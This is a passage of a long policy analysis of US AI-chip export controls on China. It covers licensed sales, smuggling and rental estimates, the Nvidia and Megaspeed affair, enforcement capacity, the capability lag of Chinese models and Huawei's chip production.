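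Both sides can cite evidence from diplomacy. American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024, and the Chinese delegation used them to protest against American restrictions. Six months later, with the controls still in force, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. That pledge required far smaller concessions from both countries than a limit on AI training would. During the Cold War, the United States signed several arms treaties with the Soviet Union while it and its allies restricted computer sales to the Soviet bloc. So controls don't rule out an agreement, even if they make the talks less friendly.

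Amodei and, in a different form, Salib and Goldstein hold the contrary view that a country at a disadvantage has more reason to negotiate. The 2025 trade talks offer some support. Treasury Secretary Bessent described the H20 restriction as "a negotiating chip", and Washington allowed the sales again as part of a settlement that restored supplies of Chinese magnets. The restriction did give Washington leverage, but Washington used it to secure minerals rather than an AI safety agreement. People who support controls mainly as leverage for safety should worry that a president could trade them away for unrelated short-term needs.

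### Hospitals, universities and other countries

Performance limits apply to a chip regardless of who buys it, so a Chinese hospital that wants to train a model on its scans faces the same limit as an arms manufacturer. Of the 732 listed Chinese organisations that Crosignani and colleagues counted, 235 were universities and other institutions. Some do military research, but a listing can also affect researchers there who work on crops or cancer.

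The October 2023 limits even covered a graphics card for video games, Nvidia's RTX 4090, which had a total processing performance (TPP) of about 5,300. Nvidia had to make a slower version for Chinese gamers. Nvidia also stood to lose sales under the AI Diffusion Rule, but Ned Finkle, its head of government affairs, correctly objected that the rule would control technology already found in ordinary gaming computers.

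Supporters of the controls usually reply that a hospital can do a lot with chips below the limits. One H20 can run a large medical model, and a university can do useful research on a few dozen. Traders have also fitted gaming cards into servers for AI work, so a blanket exemption for consumer products would leave a gap in the controls.

Critics who accept this would still prefer officials to judge the customer instead of the chip. The H200 licences were an attempt to do that, with discouraging results. Lau and colleagues cite a *New York Times* investigation that found the Commerce Department had approved about two dozen Chinese companies to buy the chips or assemble servers, including firms with ties to blacklisted companies or to suppliers of China's military. A better-staffed agency might choose more carefully, but it would still have to trust buyers not to pass the chips on.

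Renting computing power could be a better compromise for universities and hospitals. A cloud company in the United States or an allied country can see how much computing power a customer uses and can end the contract, while an exporter has no such control over a chip in Shanghai. Some controls on remote access are therefore harder to justify on narrow security grounds than limits on sales, at least for small customers. BIS allowed for this in its November 2026 rule by not restricting small rentals.

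### The Nvidia affair and Congress

Critics of export controls argue that they cut American companies' sales and encourage China to develop its own chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls "a failure" in May 2025. He said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years, and that the restrictions had spurred Chinese companies to speed up their own development.

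Lau and colleagues report that his return strengthened the effort to put chip restrictions in the defence bill. In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, Scissors and Wong (2026) accused Washington of "knowingly and aggressively protecting loopholes for China to exploit". According to Hendrix, Scott asked at the Senate hearing whether American companies could be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight".

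Members of Congress had been developing the bills for months before the affair, but it made the bills harder to oppose. At the hearing, Senator Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against Banks's GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority. Huang now said that the highest-end chips should go to American companies, and that he didn't recall calling the bill "detrimental".

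His conduct is relevant to claims that rely on Nvidia's word, such as assurances about who ends up with the company's chips. After hearing from Nvidia's general counsel, Representative Mast said Nvidia had probably had the controls of a video-game chip company, and Congress has good reason to want its own evidence of where the chips went. The affair doesn't settle whether Chinese developers would stay with CUDA or whether China would retaliate against a new rule. Crosignani and colleagues measured the cost to American suppliers without relying on Nvidia's word.

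## How Chinese developers obtain restricted computing power

Chinese developers get foreign computing power by buying chips that the US government allows companies to sell them, buying smuggled chips, and renting chips that stay outside China. Only smuggling always breaks US law, and renting was mostly lawful until November 2026.

Researchers compare amounts of computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would match a mixed stock of chips in peak speed on 8-bit numbers. An H200 counts as one, a newer B200 as about 2.5 and an H20 as about 0.15. The unit doesn't account for memory, so it understates how useful the H20 is for running finished models.

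### Licensed sales

Aqib Zakaria's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (ChinaTalk, April 2026) estimates that Chinese customers had lawfully bought foreign chips worth about 460,000 H100-equivalents. Nearly half of that came from about 1.5 million H20s. The total is the most reliable figure on the subject because Nvidia and AMD are public companies that report their sales. It excludes gaming and workstation cards. Chinese companies bought more than a million of those from Nvidia in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, though the cards mostly suit simpler work.

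The licences for the H200 and its AMD equivalent, the MI325X, could have nearly tripled the lawful total. The records that Representative Mast released list nearly 880,000 approved chips, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies asked to sell to China between December 2025 and May 2026. Mathur (2026), in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*, reports that BIS approved about 150,000 for ByteDance and a subsidiary, and about the same number for Tencent.

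The approved chips would provide as much computing power as about 880,000 H100s if all were H200s, or 1.16 million if all were MI325Xs, which are about a third faster.

Almost none of this computing power seems to have reached China. Once a sale is licensed, the customer still has to order and pay, an American laboratory has to test samples, and the Chinese authorities have to let the chips in. The records mark the approved orders as "not shipped". On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress that H200 shipments had begun but were "very few", as Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters. Nvidia has since stopped the shipments, and no public source gives a final count.

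The 880,000 figure is therefore a poor measure of Chinese capacity, but it shows how much the Commerce Department was willing to allow. The records also raise doubts about how BIS screens buyers. Mast said Nvidia's applications named two companies that US officials believed were smuggling fronts, and that BIS had approved sales to both (Arab News' *US approved sale of Nvidia, AMD chips to Chinese companies, FT reports*).

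### How researchers estimate smuggling

Researchers study chip smuggling through indictments, press investigations and advertisements. CNAS (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. Its evidence included a $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100s and the arrest in Singapore of three people suspected of diverting servers worth $390 million.

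The CNAS method multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells, both of which are uncertain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which borrows part of the method, assumes between 38 and 150 sellers in 2024, each handling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. Multiplying the low ends gives fewer than 8,000 chips, and the high ends give 1.8 million. A Monte Carlo simulation, which picks values from these ranges at random many thousands of times, shows which totals are more likely.

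Epoch AI made a second estimate by adding up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say left legitimate supply chains, reducing the total to allow for false or exaggerated claims, and then scaling it up to account for undetected smuggling. The detection rate assumed in the last step affects the result most. For example, if investigators have found diverted chips equivalent to 100,000 H100s, the true total would be 125,000 at a detection rate of 80%, 400,000 at 25%, and a million at 10%. Epoch AI's central guess is 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its report gives the top of the plausible range as 80% in one place and 60% in another.

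The supply-side estimate was about 530,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and the estimate from Chinese sellers was about 700,000. Epoch AI's combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Zakaria's estimate is 452,000, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million.

These estimates are close, but that is weaker evidence of their accuracy because Zakaria started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI reused some of its assumptions. Trade statistics are a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would produce such a gap, although countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons.

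### What US prosecutions establish

In 2025 Jensen Huang was still saying that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Kessler contradicted him, Quartz reported, and court cases have since made the claim untenable. The Texas company Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. Prosecutors said the scheme involved exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Based on the plea deal, Epoch AI counts 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China.

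In the largest case, which is still only alleged, US prosecutors charged several people who worked for the server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion of servers through an intermediary company. The indictment alleges that most of what the intermediary ordered ended up in China, including $510 million of servers that went there in April and May 2025. At Epoch AI's conversion rate, $510 million of servers is very roughly 29,000 H100-equivalents.

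All public allegations together add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Supermicro and Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, account for almost 90% of this, and the Hao Global plea accounts for less than 1%. The cases prove that organised smuggling exists and relies on intermediaries outside China, but they don't prove any of the national totals.

C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit networks, searched Chinese government records for buyers of restricted Nvidia chips. It found that universities and research institutions bought at least 56 between July 2025 and January 2026, for $1.7 million. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. A few dozen chips would add little to the training of a frontier model, but they could matter to a weapons laboratory.

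### Renting chips abroad

Alibaba and ByteDance moved some of their training to rented chips in South-East Asia after the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025, according to Jacobs's *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*.

The Institute for Progress estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian report relaying the South China Morning Post, gives the underlying figures. Counting Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign cloud services, the institute puts the total at 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026, of which about one million is rented, and expects 8.8 million in 2027, with 2.8 million rented. The rented share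 for 2026 is therefore 22%, so "a quarter" either rounds up or allows for growth late in the year.

The 2027 forecast depends on rented capacity nearly tripling in a year. It apparently assumes that renting will stay lawful, since the institute was urging Washington to restrict it. Under the November rule, that assumption holds only for small customers.

Other estimates of the rented share vary widely, mostly because researchers disagree about the total. Zakaria's April estimate was just over one million H100-equivalents, more than a third of his total of 2.8 million. In November, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* put rented clusters at roughly 1.2 million, or about a third of China's supply suitable for frontier training and a fifth of its overall supply, which implies a total of around six million. All three estimates of rented capacity are close to one million, but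 the totals differ by a factor of two.

Some of this capacity is easy to find. Epoch AI tracks overseas sites linked to Chinese tenants, and ChinaTalk reports that 94% of their computing power is at three sites in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. Rentals from ordinary cloud companies are much harder to count. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about nine million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025 were available to rent. Cloud companies don't report how much of that Chinese customers use, and the four largest American ones gave Zakaria no figures when he asked.

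Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, has found signs that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which companies are barred from exporting to China. If they did, his analysis cannot show whether they rented the chips or smuggled them.

### How the uncertainty affects the total

Zakaria's April count gives a 90% range for each source. The last two columns below show how the total changes when one estimate is moved to either end of its range and the others stay at their central values. All figures are in thousands of H100-equivalents.

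| Source | Central estimate | 90% range | Total at low end | Total at high end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases of foreign chips | 460 | 395–570 | 2,777 | 2,952 |
| Smuggled chips | 452 | 194–1,345 | 2,584 | 3,735 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904 | 560–1,100 | 2,498 | 3,038 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026 | 600–1,800 | 2,416 | 3,616 |

Smuggling and rental can each change the total by more than a million, while legal purchases barely affect it. Using Epoch AI's central figure for smuggling would raise the total by about 200,000. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips make up a third of China's computing power, compared with about a sixth in Zakaria's figures. The shares differ largely because Epoch AI leaves out rented chips.

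In the second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Nick Corvino tried to check the total by estimating how much computing power Chinese chatbots, video generators, surveillance systems and training runs need, instead of counting chips. He also arrived at 2.8 million. His estimate of the minimum installed base was 558,000, and he reached the larger number by assuming that 20% of all Chinese AI chips are in use at any moment. At 30% the estimate would be 1.9 million, and at 10% it would be 5.6 million. Because the result depends so heavily on this assumption, its match with Zakaria's count is weak support for either figure.

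### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, founded in 2023, bought Nvidia chips for data centres in South-East Asia and became an official Nvidia cloud partner. US investigators suspect that it diverted some of them to China. A Bloomberg investigation found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, while Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites accounted for about 86,000. The missing 50,000 would have the computing power of roughly 111,000 H100s. They could be in China, in storage or at a site that Nvidia didn't inspect, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that Megaspeed diverted none.

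Megaspeed says that its business is lawful and that it complies with US export controls. No court has found otherwise.

The investigation of Megaspeed began in 2024, according to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments summarised in Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). In May 2025 Commerce asked Nvidia for its sales records, and the next month Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list. The Justice Department later took over the criminal inquiry. Lau and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report that this happened in late 2025, after Nvidia's lawyers called Commerce's agents. Commerce says it followed proper procedure, and House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia influenced the case.

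On 29 October 2026, the *Times* reported that US intelligence officials considered Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. He acknowledged an affair and resigned, but the board reinstated him on 23 November after President Trump intervened. China called the spying accusation "groundless". Megaspeed says Alice Huang left the company in August 2025.

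On the day of Huang's return, Commerce added Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List, citing a significant risk of diversion. Licence applications for exports to them face a presumption of denial. One of the six is Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba that had lent money to Megaspeed's Malaysian business. Alibaba calls Apex's listing "erroneous" and says Apex never diverted restricted chips (*US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026)).

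The listing came 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. It can keep the company from buying more hardware or spare parts, but it doesn't recover any chips that have already gone. A criminal investigation can justify some delay, since a public listing warns the suspects. This reason is weaker here because Nvidia's refusal to sell had presumably warned them already.

Commerce also left companies other than Megaspeed off the list. It had added no entries since October 2025, and The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) repeats a June Reuters report that the department had held back listings of DeepSeek and the Chinese memory maker CXMT. The pause began the month Trump and Xi agreed to their trade truce, so a shortage of investigators probably wasn't the only cause.

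### Staff, location checks and rewards

BIS is a small agency for the size of this trade. Its budget was about $191 million in fiscal year 2024, less than a tenth of the value of the servers in the Supermicro indictment, and one export control officer covered all of South-East Asia and Australasia. At the July 2026 hearing, Kessler defended a request for another $215 million and called his enforcement unit overburdened, according to Legis1. A separate bill, the BIS STRENGTH Act, would add staff. The November rule will add about a hundred licence applications a year and require BIS to assess what data centres report about their customers.

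Money would help with inspections abroad and speed up licensing, but it wouldn't have made officials take an Entity List decision they were unwilling to take. In May 2026 BIS issued guidance that let companies keep using controlled hardware they had bought without a licence, and the think tank FDD (2026) complained that the guidance announced no new means of enforcement.

Nvidia has started doing some of this work itself. Its Fleet Intelligence tracking software could have exposed a gap like Megaspeed's much earlier if Megaspeed had kept it running. Nvidia has also cut its list of authorised Asian buyers by more than half and, according to the *Financial Times*, told partners that at least 51% of their services must go to non-Chinese customers. Nvidia has not confirmed that quota. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could meet the quota and still rent 49,000 to Chinese companies, about 65 times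 the November rule's licensing threshold.

Warehouse managers and salespeople can know about export violations that inspectors and software miss. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in April 2025, would pay people who report violations between 10% and 30% of the resulting fines and protect them from retaliation. BIS can fine an exporter up to twice the value of an illegal sale. For a $120 million sale, the maximum fine would be $240 million, of which the informant would receive $24 million to $72 million.

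Collecting the fine could be difficult, though, because a shell company in a third country may have no assets. The programme would therefore work best against established server makers and distributors. American law can do little for an informant whose employer is in Malaysia or China. The bill will expire in January unless Congress passes it first, and it is not among the three chip measures that congressional leaders agreed to put in the defence bill.

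### Failed controls or weak enforcement

Chinese developers obtained most of this computing power lawfully. In Zakaria's April count, legal purchases, smuggling and rental total about 1.9 million H100-equivalents. Smuggling makes up less than a quarter of that, or almost a third using Epoch AI's higher smuggling figure. The rest was lawful because officials wrote rules that allowed the H20 and did not restrict renting. The evidence therefore doesn't fully fit either of the conclusions people have drawn from these leaks, that chip controls can't work or that the government has never properly enforced them.

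Critics can point out that buyers find another route when officials close one. After the April 2025 restriction on the H20, smugglers sold more than $1 billion worth of chips in China within about three months, according to the *Financial Times*. When Nvidia shortened its list of approved buyers, more Chinese companies turned to leasing. Moonshot has since discussed renting Blackwell chips in Europe. Selling restricted chips is also legal inside China, so American investigators get no help from the police there.

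Smuggled chips are expensive. Tom's Hardware reports that a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips that sells for about $600,000 elsewhere sold for $2.8 million in China in 2026, which gives a developer about a fifth as much computing power for its money. Epoch AI's report in April had put typical black-market prices at only one and a half to two times the manufacturer's. Growing demand explains some of the increase, but prices would not stay so high if smugglers could bring in as many chips as buyers wanted.

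Two companies account for most of the alleged smuggling, and three sites for most of the tracked rental capacity, so regulators have obvious places to start. The actual activity may be less concentrated than this suggests, because large schemes attract more attention than small ones. No plausible enforcement budget could stop every shipment of a few dozen chips, so controls are much better suited to limiting frontier training than to keeping chips from a single military laboratory.

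On this evidence, the leakage is due more to loose rules and weak enforcement than to any impossibility of control. Critics can fairly reply that a policy has to be judged by how the government in charge will carry it out. ChinaTalk welcomed the November rule but doubts that Commerce will enforce it, and worries about the exemption for recommender systems. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69% of its revenue from a customer that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, whose business relies on such systems. If BIS accepts loose claims that rented chips are used only to recommend videos, much of the Johor capacity could stay with its present tenants after the licensing deadline of 17 February 2027.

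## Whether the controls have slowed Chinese AI or strengthened Chinese chipmakers

Chip controls could slow China's AI developers and strengthen its chipmakers at the same time. A Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia has less computing power and becomes a likely customer for Huawei. Rising Huawei sales therefore don't show that Chinese models have caught up, and a Chinese model that nearly matches an American one doesn't show that Huawei can replace Nvidia. The evidence on models is better because outsiders can test them, whereas Huawei publishes little about how many chips it makes.

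### How far Chinese models trail

Evaluators usually express the gap between Chinese and American models as a lag in months. They score a new Chinese model and find when an American model first scored as high. Most compare open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, with closed ones. Nearly all the best open-weight models are Chinese, so this comparison is a fair substitute for one between the two countries, though it leaves out closed Chinese models such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

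Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models lagged by an average of four months between January and May 2026 on its Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one score. The gap was 8 points, about as much as OpenAI gained between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and 7 points.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, found a lag twice as long. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. It judged the model about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked only two months behind.

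CAISI's method treats models like students and benchmark tasks like exam questions. It estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, so that the chance of a correct answer is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \delta)}}$$

CAISI then converts ability to a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

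Most of the gap came from tests that developers are less likely to have prepared for. DeepSeek V4 Pro was within three percentage points of GPT-5.5 on all three mathematics tests. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which a model rewrites software in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI belongs to the same department that runs the chip controls, which is a reason for some caution, but it committed to its set of tests before seeing the results.

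The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured only hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a lag of four to seven months for two Chinese models, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, and GLM-5.2 matched American models released four months earlier. AISI also had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. GLM-5.2 got as far as a model less than seven months older, but DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the best model of its time, so the four-to-seven-month range slightly understates DeepSeek's lag.

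How Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, compares with American models depends heavily on the test. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the evaluator Arena ranked it above Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at designing web pages and other interfaces. A week later, the British and American institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), for which they gave the model 41 known flaws in Chrome's code and asked it to write attacks. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

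The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain this unevenness. A developer can copy only the answers it can get, and American companies block many hacking requests in their public models. Moonshot denies that distillation accounts for Kimi K3's performance.

Bloomberg Intelligence gave the smallest estimate of the gap. In October, it found that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles, while Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. According to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026), the gap had fallen to 3% from 15% earlier in the year, which Bloomberg Intelligence's analyst saw as a reason to doubt that the US could keep its lead. But when several models score above 80 on the same test, a two-point difference may hide a large one on harder work, as the mathematics scores did in CAISI's evaluation.

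| Date in 2026 | Models compared with the American frontier | Test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–May | Leading open-weight models | Many benchmarks combined | 4 months |
| April | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks, two of them non-public | About 8 months |
| By July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months |
| July | Kimi K3 | Writing attacks on browser flaws | Full control of 0 targets out of 41, against 20 |
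| October | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | LiveBench | 3% lower score |
| October | GLM-5.3 | Hacking benchmarks combined | 6 to 7 months |
| November | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Artificial Analysis index | 47 points, against 65 |

The October figure for GLM-5.3 comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and the November scores come from Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The overall lag, now three to six months, could grow to nine, according to Tom's Hardware. Part of the November gap comes from changes Artificial Analysis had just made to its tests, which slightly disadvantaged Chinese models.

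A lag measured in months can also stay short while the frontier moves far ahead. In June, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, a model only 3.4 months older, with both scoring about 51 on the Artificial Analysis index. By then, Anthropic had released Fable 5, which scored 60. The 3.4-month lag doesn't show how soon a Chinese developer would reach that score.

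These results support a lag of roughly four to eight months for Chinese AI through most of 2026. The lag is longer on hacking, and longer on unpublished tests than on public ones.

### Why a small gap in quality fits a large gap in computing power

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies own more than 70% of the world's AI computing power. Google alone has the equivalent of about five million H100s, a quarter of the total. According to a count published by ChinaTalk, all Chinese developers together had the equivalent of about 2.8 million in April 2026, including chips they rented abroad.

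A country can train one good model with only a small part of its chips. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-V3.2 took 4.2 × 10^24 operations and, more speculatively, that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25, about 16 times as many. At 50% utilisation, 10,000 H100s, less than 0.5% of China's total, would finish the DeepSeek run in ten days and the GPT-5 run in about five months.

Extra training compute also improves models less than one might expect. DeepSeek-V3.2 came out four months after GPT-5 and scored 146.5 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 150.0 for GPT-5. By the same speculative estimates, xAI's Grok 4 used 86 times as much training compute as Kimi K2.5, which came out six months later and scored slightly higher. These comparisons favor the Chinese models, because the later developer can copy methods and answers from the earlier one. They also leave out experiments that never led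 to a release, which use many more chips than the final run.

Serving users takes computing power for every answer, so if two countries run equally demanding models and one has a tenth of the chips, it can answer about a tenth as many questions. Chinese developers reduce this disadvantage by making models that are cheap to run. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than OpenAI's similarly capable GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. An American company can also download an open-weight Chinese model and run it on American chips, so a Chinese model can have many more users than China's data centres could serve.

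### What the developers say about shortages

DeepSeek has been unusually direct about its lack of chips. ARY News' *China's DeepSeek to make permanent 75% price cut* reports that when the company launched V4 in April 2026, it said "constraints in high-end compute capacity" limited the supply of the Pro version, which cost up to 12 times as much as the smaller Flash. DeepSeek expected the shortage to ease in the second half of the year, when Huawei was due to ship large systems built from its new Ascend 950 chips.

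The price of DeepSeek's V4 Pro is a poor measure of the company's shortage of computing capacity. The model started at $3.48 per million tokens of output, according to Fortune (2026), when OpenAI charged $30 and Anthropic $25. DeepSeek made a 75% price cut permanent in May, before Huawei's systems were due. It may have wanted to attract customers more than to ration capacity, or it may have found a cheaper way to run the model.

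Moonshot depends more on foreign chips. It has released a major model about every six months, and internally expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to an unnamed source in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Business Times. The same person said that capacity inside China couldn't make up the shortfall, and guessed that Kimi K4 might slip to the middle of 2027.

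Reuters' sources also said that Z.AI had missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. The sources thought the new limits on rented chips could push the release into 2027. Anthropic had reported nearly 200 million exchanges with its models that it linked to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, so losing that training data could matter a good deal.

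A shortage of chips also makes it harder for Chinese laboratories to recruit. Qian writes in the December 2026 essay *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that researchers in Chinese laboratories have less freedom to try new ideas and earn about an eighth of what American laboratories pay. Of 100 Chinese-born researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. The pay gap would draw some researchers to the United States even if Chinese laboratories had plenty of chips.

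### How much Huawei can make

Huawei's own production targets are large. TrendForce (2026) cites a report that the company planned to make about 600,000 Ascend 910C chips in 2026, and domain-b's *DeepSeek V4 puts Huawei Ascend 950PR at center of China's AI race* gives a target of about 750,000 for the newer 950 series.

Huawei's two production targets add up to a smaller total when converted to H100-equivalents. Tom's Hardware lists the Ascend 950DT at 1,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, about half an H100. The 910C is closer to four-fifths of an H100. If Huawei met both targets, its output would be equivalent to roughly 860,000 H100s.

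Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. If Huawei's 860,000 H100-equivalents were 4% of Nvidia's output, Nvidia would produce more than 21 million that year, about as many as the whole world owned at the end of 2025. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank that supports the controls, gives the same shares that Anthropic cites, 4% for 2026 and 2% for 2027. Its estimates assume that Huawei will make two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, which is deliberately higher than the company's reported targets.

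Huawei's individual chips are several years behind Nvidia's. Nvidia's new Rubin processor can do 35,000 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers, while Huawei's 950DT can do 2,000 trillion. Rubin can also read its memory about five times as fast. Huawei plans to release the Ascend 970 in 2028 with memory that moves 14.4 terabytes a second, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*. That is still slower than Rubin's memory, which Tom's Hardware puts at 19 terabytes a second or more.

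Some press reports place the Ascend 950PR, a version meant for running models, between the H100 and the H200. That can't be right for 8-bit speed if the 950DT's figure is typical of the series. The more favourable comparisons seem to rely on speed with 4-bit numbers, a format the H100 and H200 can't process directly.

Huawei tries to compensate by linking very large numbers of chips, and China's cheap electricity makes this less costly than elsewhere. Huawei also needs software that works as well as Nvidia's, and the evidence that it has this is mixed. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes a run on 128 Ascend 910C chips that fine-tuned DeepSeek's V4-Flash for 800 steps without a failure. The run processed at most about 840 million tokens, while training a large model from scratch takes trillions. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) reports that a popular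 program for serving models still has only some of its features on Ascend, and that these vary by version.

### Chips, machines and memory

A single judgement on the controls would be misleading, because those on finished chips help Huawei by removing its strongest competitor, while those on chipmaking machines and memory hurt it by limiting what it can build.

The machine controls affect SMIC, the Shanghai company that makes most of Huawei's processors. Without extreme-ultraviolet scanners, SMIC is limited to roughly the 7-nanometre generation, which TSMC reached in 2018. Good figures on SMIC's yield, the share of dies on a wafer that work, aren't public. The AI Track's *Huawei Could Take 60% of China's AI Chip Market* (2026) says only that the yield is below TSMC's. It cites a JP Morgan estimate that a finished Ascend takes about eight months to make, against three for similar TSMC chips.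 Huawei therefore has to commit money for longer and can't respond quickly to a surge in orders.

SMIC may still be able to make more processors than Huawei needs. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimates that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and that Huawei would need at most 20,000 a month to make millions of dies. If so, the controls on chipmaking machines limit the speed of each chip more than the number Huawei can build.

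High-bandwidth memory is currently the tighter limit, and the United States bars Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron from selling it to China. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) reports that no Chinese company can yet make it in volume, although CXMT, the largest Chinese maker of ordinary memory, is reportedly doing early production runs. Huawei ships high-bandwidth memory of its own design but won't name the manufacturer.

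Epoch AI thinks that Huawei's AI chip output would be only about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Most of its 2026 output therefore seems to depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory, or on slower substitutes. Stockpiles run out, so Huawei could struggle in 2027 unless CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, succeeds in producing high-bandwidth memory.

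CXMT will at least have the money to try. It made a net profit of about $19.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026, after a loss a year earlier. High memory prices explain much of the profit, so American policy can't account for all of it. Controls on chipmaking machines restrict CXMT too, since it has no extreme-ultraviolet scanners.

If the aim is to hold Huawei back, this evidence favours Ben Thompson's proposal to sell chips but withhold chipmaking machines, with memory withheld too. Blocking chips but not machines or memory would help Huawei most. The actual policy has mostly blocked all three, with gaps in each.

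### Beijing's own choices

China wanted its own chip industry long before October 2022. It set up a chip fund in 2014, and a year later its industrial plan, Made in China 2025, set a goal of meeting 70% of the country's needs for core components and materials by 2025. Huawei launched the first Ascend 910 in 2019.

American pressure also began before October 2022. Washington temporarily cut off the telecoms company ZTE from American suppliers in 2018, put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, and stopped TSMC from making Huawei's chips in 2020. By then the Dutch government, under American pressure, had stopped ASML from shipping extreme-ultraviolet scanners to China. So the years before 2022 don't show what China would have done without that pressure, though the 2014 fund and the 2015 plan came before all of these measures.

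Chinese spending on chipmaking rose after the export controls. In 2024 a third national chip fund raised 344 billion yuan, about as much as the first two combined. Spending would probably have risen somewhat anyway because of the AI boom.

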